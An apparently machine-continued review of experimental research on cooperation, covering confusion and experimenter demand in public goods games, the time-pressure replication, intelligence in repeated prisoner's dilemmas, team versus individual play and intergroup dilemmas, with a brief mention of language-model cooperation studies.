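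Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) object in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior* that Wang and colleagues can't show that training reduced confusion, because they had no comparison group with ordinary instructions. Fosgaard and Wengström add that substantial giving to computers is itself a sign that confusion remained. Wang, Li and colleagues answer in *Reply to Strømland et al* that experimenters should minimise confusion and not use it to explain cooperation.

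A more recent experiment suggests that both sides had overlooked a cue in the form, since asking for a separate contribution for every amount the partner might give implies that the answers should differ. Katuščák and Miklánek (2025), in *De-biasing the Measurement of Conditional Cooperation*, tested this with 259 people in Prague. They simplified the game to two players with ten tokens each and m = 0.75, handed out a full table of earnings, and went over each person's quiz answers individually.

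Some participants chose a contribution for each amount their partner might give. Others chose one for each value of a random number unrelated to the partner. In both conditions, half of the participants could instead name one fixed contribution or have a random amount chosen from a range.

| | Conditional cooperators | Free-riders | Fixed contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's contribution, no further options | 65% | 20% | 2% |
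| Partner's contribution, further options | 40% | 37% | 19% |
| Random number, no further options | 29% | 24% | 11% |
| Random number, further options | 5% | 36% | 53% |

More than a quarter of participants "matched" a meaningless number when they didn't have the further options, despite all the explanation they had received. Almost nobody did when the options were added, and conditional cooperation with a real partner fell from 65% to 40%. Katuščák and Miklánek attribute this to experimenter demand, where people do what they think the experimenter expects. Experimenter demand may also explain some of the matching in experiments with computers. If so, those experiments overstate how confused people are, and the usual tables overstate how many people really want to match others.

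Cooperation fell much less than matching did. When participants could respond to a real partner, the share who gave nothing rose by 17 points when they had the further options, but almost as many moved to a fixed contribution. Before any of this, all 259 participants had made an ordinary contribution. They had the earnings table in front of them and had received individual help with the quiz, which left little room for misunderstanding. They still gave 47% of their tokens on average, about what people give in a standard single-round experiment. The high return probably helped, since participants lost only a quarter of a token's value by giving it.

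### Deciding in ten seconds

Explaining a game changes what people know, while time pressure is supposed to change only how much they think. Rand, Greene and Nowak (2012), in *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed*, had people play a single round in groups of four with m = 0.5. Some had to decide within ten seconds, while others had to wait at least ten seconds. Those who decided quickly gave more, as the social heuristics hypothesis predicts.

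In 2017, 21 laboratories repeated one of these experiments with a method and analysis they had fixed in advance. Samantha Bouwmeester, Peter Verkoeijen and colleagues report the results in *Registered Replication Report: Rand, Greene, and Nowak (2012)*. The answer depends on how the analysis treats participants who missed the deadline. Of those told to decide within ten seconds, 65.9% took longer, while only 7.5% of those told to wait answered too soon.

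| Extra contribution under time pressure | Original experiment | 21 laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Only people who kept to the time limit | 15.3 points | 10.4 points |
| Everyone | 8.6 points | −0.4 points |

Leaving out the people who missed the deadline spoils the comparison, even though they didn't decide under the intended pressure. The experimenters assigned people to the two conditions at random, so on average the people in each were equally generous. After the exclusions, the time-pressure condition contains only people who can decide within ten seconds, while the other still contains nearly everybody.

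Suppose that time pressure has no effect, and that 34% of people naturally decide fast and give 60% of their money, while the other 66% decide slowly and give 44%. If the analysis includes everyone, both conditions average 49%. If it includes only those who met the deadline, the time-pressure condition averages 60% and the other about 49%, a gap of about 11 points. A 16-point difference between naturally fast and slow people would therefore be enough to produce the whole effect that the laboratories found among those who met the deadline.

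Counting everyone, including participants who did not obey the time limit, dilutes any real effect. If time pressure had raised contributions by 10 points among the third who obeyed it and had no effect on the rest, the overall difference would have been about 3.4 points. The laboratories found a slightly negative difference. A small effect could still exist, but the large one in the original paper probably came from comparing different kinds of people.

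Even a clean effect of time pressure would be hard to interpret. Goeschl and Lohse (2018) point out in *Cooperation in Public Good Games* that hurrying people may confuse them, and that confused people contribute. *Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?* reports an experiment that tried to check this by varying both time pressure and whether the other players were people or computers. The researchers also explained the payoff rule and worked through an example. They found no effect of time pressure, and four closer repetitions of the original procedure showed none either.

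Experimenters can also limit thinking by having people memorise a string of digits while deciding (known as cognitive load), tiring them with a demanding task beforehand, or asking them to trust their feelings. Rand's 2016 meta-analysis, *Cooperation, fast and slow*, combined 67 studies of all these kinds, with 17,647 participants. When cooperating couldn't benefit people later, they cooperated 17.3% more in the conditions that favoured intuition, but there was no significant difference when it could. Rand's 2019 update covered 91 experiments without such later benefits and still found that favouring intuition increased cooperation.

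Kvarven, Strømland and colleagues (2020), in *The intuitive cooperation hypothesis revisited*, analysed 82 experiments with 29,315 participants and also found a positive effect, though a much weaker one. It depended entirely on six experiments that asked people to rely on emotion instead of reason. Without those six, intuition had no detectable effect, whether the experimenters had used time pressure, cognitive load or mental fatigue. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether those six experiments belong with the rest. There is a good case for separating them, because an instruction to follow one's feelings, as well as limiting thought, may suggest that the warm-hearted choice is the right one.

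Language models offer another test of this idea, because researchers can vary how much a model reasons before it answers. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (February 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o in a single-round public goods game with groups of four, running 100 trials in each condition. The model cooperated in 96% of trials when it answered directly, and far less often when the prompt asked it to reason step by step or reconsider its first answer. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (June 2025) compared ordinary models with ones built to reason at length, such as OpenAI's o1 series, in a public goods game where players could enforce norms. The ordinary models cooperated about as much as people do, while the reasoning models often failed to sustain cooperation. These results are clearer than those from time-pressure experiments with people, but they are weak evidence about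 people. A model's immediate answer reflects the text and feedback its developers trained it on, which may favour cooperative answers for reasons unrelated to how humans decide. Newer models have also replaced the ones tested.

### Intelligence in games that continue

Better reasoning can increase cooperation in a game with no known last round. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) tested participants' abstract reasoning and placed high and low scorers in separate sessions. Participants in each session played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with changing partners. After each round, the game with the current partner had a three-quarters chance of continuing.

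High-scoring and low-scoring groups began with similar rates of cooperation. Cooperation then rose until almost complete in the high-scoring groups and declined in the low-scoring ones. The gap came from small but persistent differences in how people responded to a partner who had cooperated, and these differences added up over many games.

The payoffs show what the players had to work out. Mutual cooperation gave each player 48 and mutual defection gave each 25. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the cooperator got 12. Someone who defects on a cooperative partner gains 2 points in that round. But when a game continues with probability three-quarters, a player can expect three more rounds on average. If the partner responds by defecting for good, she can expect

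50 + 3 × 25 = 125 from defecting, and 48 + 3 × 48 = 192 from continuing to cooperate.

A player who looks only at the current round sees the gain of 2 but misses the loss of 69 that follows, so her limited reasoning leads her to defect. In a single round with the same payoffs, there is no later loss, so a player who compares her options carefully will defect if she cares only about her own earnings. Kanazawa and Fontaine (2013) found this pattern in *Intelligent people defect more in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma game*.

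So the two results are compatible, because skilled reasoners move towards whatever serves them best, which differs between the games. In support of this reading, Proto and colleagues also found that high and low scorers cooperated at similar rates when the probability of another round was only one half. Cooperation was still the better choice against a partner who would retaliate, but its advantage was much smaller, at 96 points compared with 75 for defecting. If intelligent people just had kinder habits, high scorers should have cooperated more than low scorers in that game too.

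The experiment compared people who already differed in intelligence, since the researchers couldn't assign it at random. They took care to make the groups similar in other respects, but the groups may still have differed in, for example, how much they trusted strangers or how carefully they followed instructions.

### Which limits raise cooperation

People contribute more in public goods games with a single round or a fixed number of rounds when they fail to see that free-riding pays more. Several research teams have found this using different methods, so the finding is fairly secure, but how much cooperation it explains is uncertain. Andreoni attributes at least a third of cooperative choices to confusion, and Houser and Kurzban attribute about half of all contributions to it. Experiments with computers suggest an even larger share, but their estimates probably include the effects of habit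 and experimenter demand. Participants in Munich and Prague still gave 40% to 47% of their endowments after careful explanations. Ignorance of the payoffs can't fully explain those contributions, although the participants may have been expecting others to choose as they did or following a rule they liked.

There is little reason to think that a shortage of time or attention raises cooperation. The replication and the later meta-analysis had so many participants that they would probably have found a large effect. This only partly weakens the social heuristics hypothesis, because people may cooperate out of habit and keep doing so however long they think, as the experience of Callaway and colleagues' participants suggests.

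The effect of limited foresight depends on whether players know when the game will end. In games without a known end, it makes people defect when they would do better to cooperate, and Proto and colleagues give good evidence of this for two-player games. When players know the last round, they need enough foresight to see that early cooperation benefits them before more foresight can undo that cooperation, as happened in the longer games that Embrey and colleagues studied. Groups in games with a known end may therefore do best when their members reason moderately well, but nobody has yet shown this by grouping people by ability and having them play such games.

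## Do groups that decide as a unit cooperate more than individuals?

A team or committee that acts as one player can discuss the game before it chooses, so its members can correct each other's mistakes. If oversights cause some of the cooperation in single-round dilemmas, the group should cooperate less in them than an individual would. It should cooperate more in long games, where cooperation is often in a player's interest. But members may feel they owe it to each other to do better than the other side, which could make them more competitive even if they reason no better. Researchers have mostly studied this by having two small teams play a prisoner's dilemma and comparing them with two individuals. Teammates usually earn the same amount, so they face no dilemma among themselves.

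### Why teams defect more often

In the prisoner's dilemma, teams usually defect more than individuals, a pattern psychologists call the discontinuity effect. *Beyond the Group Mind* (Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues, 2003) reviewed 130 comparisons and found that groups generally competed with each other more than individuals did. The gap was larger when the conflict of interest was severe, when group members decided jointly instead of separately, and when participants could communicate freely, apparently because talking to an opponent reassures individuals more than it reassures groups. The gap was smaller when the experimenters made the opponent simply reciprocate.

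Fear and greed could each make teams defect more than individuals. A team may expect another team to be greedier than a lone stranger would be, and defect to protect itself. Its members may also encourage each other to be selfish, while a person deciding alone gets no such encouragement. Outsiders also can't tell which member proposed defecting, which protects that member from some of the blame.

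*Are Groups more Rational than Individuals?* (Kugler, Kausel and Kocher, 2012) describes an experiment by Garza, Becker and Kugler that separated fear from greed by comparing the prisoner's dilemma with two other games. In Chicken, mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players, so a player who fears the other will defect should cooperate, and only greed is a reason to defect. In a stag hunt, exploiting a cooperator gains nothing, so only fear is a reason to defect. Teams defected more than individuals in both games, by similar amounts, and the gap was significantly larger in the prisoner's dilemma, where both motives apply. Better reasoning alone doesn't easily explain the stag hunt result, since both teams earn the most if both cooperate.

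People might become more competitive because they belong to a group or because they face one. Winquist and Larson (2004), in *Source of the discontinuity effect*, found support for both explanations, but more for belonging to a group.

Even if no one becomes greedier or more fearful, a team can also defect more often than its members would alone. In a study by Morgan and Tindale, a single member who wanted to defect led the group to do so more than half the time. Suppose 30% of people want to defect. In a random group of three, exactly one member wants to defect 44% of the time, and two or three do 22% of the time. If a lone defector persuades the others in half of these cases and two or three always get their way, the group defects 44% of the time. With a majority vote and no persuasion, it would defect only 22% of the time.

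Groups do particularly well on problems whose answer is easy to recognise once someone points it out. The advantage of defecting in a single round may be such an answer. If people cooperate partly because they miss this advantage, a team needs only one member who sees it and can point it out to the others. Teams are therefore less likely to cooperate by mistake, even though such mistakes make people richer when they play as individuals. But that member may also persuade the others by appealing to their distrust or loyalty, so Morgan and Tindale's result doesn't show that the others had misunderstood the game.

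### Whether teams reason better

Economists have found a similar pattern in many other games. *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions* (Charness and Sutter, 2012) concludes that groups are more likely than individuals to make the choices that standard game theory predicts. Kugler and colleagues' review reached the same conclusion, with several exceptions.

Teams cooperate less than individuals in the centipede game, and both sides can earn less as a result. Two players take turns deciding whether to stop the game or pass. Each pass increases the total to be divided, but if the other player then stops, the player who passed gets less than she would have by stopping herself. Backward induction predicts that the first player will stop at once. Individuals rarely do. In one early experiment, only 37 of 662 games ended at the first decision. Teams stop significantly earlier than individuals,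 which leaves a smaller total to divide.

Teams don't always reason better than individuals at first. In another game, players choose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The only equilibrium is for everyone to choose zero. Teams and individuals choose similar numbers in the first round, but teams get closer to zero in later rounds and adapt much faster to what others have chosen.

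Good reasoning and competitiveness lead to different choices in an auction for an item of unknown value that is worth the same to every bidder. The winner is often the bidder who most overestimated its value, so eager bidders tend to lose money. Cox and Hayne found that experienced groups whose members shared the same information overbid more than individuals. But in a company takeover experiment by Casari, Zhang and Jackson, groups bid better than individuals.

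Groups may be both more far-sighted and more competitive than individuals. Gillet, Schram and Sonnemans had groups and individuals decide how much to take from a resource. Groups were less short-sighted than individuals when they had the resource to themselves, but more competitive when several users could take from it.

### When teams learn to cooperate more

If teams are better than individuals at learning which strategies earn more, they should become more cooperative than individuals in games where cooperation earns more. Cooper and Kagel tested this in *Using Team Discussions to Understand Behavior in Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2023), with 104 individuals and 58 teams of two at Ohio State University. Teammates exchanged typed messages, chose together, and each received the team's full payoff. Teams and individuals never played each other.

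In each round, each side got 105 points if both cooperated and 75 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 175 and the other got 5. After every round, the game had a 90% chance of continuing, so games lasted ten rounds on average. Players faced a new opponent after each game. By the same calculation as for the games of Embrey and colleagues, cooperating until the other side defects is better than always defecting if the chance that the opponent also plays this way is above 26%.

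| | Individuals | Teams |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides cooperated in round 1, first game | 19% | 10% |
| Both sides cooperated in round 1, last game compared | 37% | 55% |
| Pairs no longer both cooperating in round 3, after both cooperated in round 1 | 16% | 1% |
| Average changes of outcome during a game | 1.43 | 0.85 |

Teams at first cooperated less than individuals, as the discontinuity effect would predict, but overtook them with experience. Session averages gave only modest evidence that cooperation grew faster among teams (p = 0.075), because there were just six sessions of each kind. Regressions that accounted for experience and game length gave stronger evidence. Psychologists' experiments typically consist of one long game against the same opponent, so their teams may not have started enough new games to learn to cooperate.

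In 2016, Kagel and McGee had found much the same in games where everyone knew which round was the last. Inexperienced teams cooperated less than individuals in the early rounds, and experienced teams cooperated more. So discussion seems to change cooperation in repeated games much as higher intelligence did in the experiment by Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, though the more intelligent players didn't start out less cooperative.

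The messages show that most teams that defected at first did so because they feared the other team would defect. After long discussions, often spread over several games, they realised that mutual cooperation would earn more and tried cooperating for a few rounds to see whether their opponents would follow. When teammates disagreed about whether to change course, they stuck with what they had been doing 87% of the time. This made teams better than individuals at keeping cooperation going but slower to escape mutual defection.

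The teams' reasoning was still far from perfect. Few planned for everything their opponents might do, and most improvised as the game went on. Some defected around the tenth round because they thought the game was due to end, although the chance of another round was always 90%.

In *Cooperation through communication*, Kagel (2018) let opponents talk freely before playing a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. Individuals and two-person teams both cooperated in 95% to 100% of first rounds, and they talked mostly about how much more they could earn by cooperating. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that free communication widens the gap between groups and individuals. Mutual encouragement and anonymity may have little effect in teams of only two, but Kagel's experiment doesn't test that.

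### Separating discussion from loyalty

Cooper and Kagel also paired some participants with a silent partner, who earned the same amount but had no say in the decisions. These participants behaved much like individuals playing for themselves. Earning money for a teammate was therefore not enough to produce the differences between teams and individuals, which seem to come from talking and deciding together. But loyalty and self-interest both favoured cooperation in this long game, so the test couldn't show whether loyalty makes people compete when competing would help their teammates.

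Single-round experiments without discussion suggest that groups cooperate less than individuals. *Power effects on interindividual and intergroup competition* (Wildschut and Insko, 2025) studied 398 students in Southampton who each made one choice. Some thought they were playing as individuals, and others thought they belonged to a group of about ten that would decide by majority vote, though they never communicated with the other members. In the standard version of the game, competing raised a player's own payoff by 20 and lowered the other side's by 40. Students in groups competed more than individuals, even though nobody had pointed out the advantage of doing so. The gap was about the same when one side had more power over the payoffs. However, one vote in ten rarely decides the outcome, so members may also have felt less responsible for what their group did.

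*Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism* (Wildschut, van Horen and Hart, 2015) tested loyalty more directly. Female students sat in separate cubicles, three on each side of a laboratory, and each played a single prisoner's dilemma with the person opposite. Some were told that they were playing for themselves, while others were told that the three people on their side were a group and would share their earnings equally. Each student could talk to her opponent by video for a minute, but could not talk to the people on her own side. Half expected to meet those people afterwards to discuss their decisions, while the rest expected their choices to stay private.

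| Share who competed | Expected to discuss their choice | Expected it to stay private |
|---|---|---|
| Playing as individuals | 14% | 17% |
| Playing as group members | 50% | 26% |

Group members competed almost twice as often when they expected to answer to their group, while accountability hardly affected individuals. About half of the group members thought their group wanted them to compete, whether or not their choices were private, but they seem to have followed this expectation mainly when the others would find out. Better understanding can't explain the increase, because members didn't discuss their choices in either condition. A simple wish for money can't explain it either, since a member would keep only a third of whatever she gained by competing. The difference in how accountability affected groups and individuals was only just statistically significant (p = 0.041), so the result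 needs replicating. *Reduction of Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity*, by Pinter, Insko and colleagues, describes a similar result, in which leaders who had to answer to their groups competed more than individuals.

Loyalty to a group doesn't always earn it more money. In *Coping with noise in social dilemmas*, Reinders Folmer, Wildschut and colleagues (2017) had 294 students in Amsterdam play 35 rounds, either for themselves or as a group's representative. In each round they could give up to ten coins to another player, who was secretly a computer playing tit-for-tat. A coin was worth 50 cents to the giver and 100 to the receiver. Since the computer returned as many coins as it received, giving was the profitable choice for both representatives and individuals until near the end.

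Representatives gave slightly less in the first round, but from then on they gave as much as individuals did, about 6.1 coins. In another condition, the computer reduced one side's gift by three coins every fourth round, and the receiver couldn't tell whether this was deliberate. Individuals then gave 5.8 coins on average, but representatives gave only 5.0. People who thought well of the other player coped better with these errors. Representatives were less inclined to do so, and their distrust cost their groups money.

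### Cooperating against another group

Loyalty can also increase cooperation among members who decide separately. In the intergroup prisoner's dilemma, members of two teams choose individually whether to contribute to their own team, and each contribution benefits their teammates and harms the other team. Suppose two teams of four play, and everyone has 20 points. Each point contributed gives 0.4 points to every member of the contributor's team and takes 0.4 from every member of the other. A member who contributes a point therefore loses 0.6 herself and gives her teammates 1.2 in total, as in an ordinary public goods game with m = 0.4.

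| Who contributes everything | Each member of team A ends with | Each member of team B ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20 | 20 |
| Team A only | 32 | −12 |
| Both teams | 0 | 0 |

Experiments have found that a rival group makes people more willing to contribute. Bornstein and Ben-Yossef reported in 1994 that members cooperated markedly more when their group faced a rival than in a single-group dilemma with the same structure. *Experimental study of repeated team-games* (1996) compared the two games over 40 rounds and also found more cooperation with a rival, at least initially. Neither a wish to earn more for oneself nor equal concern for everyone can explain this, because contributing costs the contributor money and makes the eight players poorer overall. Team reasoning can explain it if members asking what "we" should do count only their own team.

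Krueger has suggested that people project their own choices strongly onto their own group and only weakly onto others. In the example, let q be how much a player's own contribution of one point raises what she expects from each teammate, and r how much it raises what she expects from each opponent. Contributing pays if

1.2q − 1.6r > 0.6.

If she projects equally onto everyone, this condition never holds, because she expects to lose more from her opponents' extra contributions than she gains from her teammates'. If she projects only onto her teammates, it holds when q is above 0.5. But if the members of both teams reason this way, all eight contribute everything and end up with nothing, although each could have kept 20 points.
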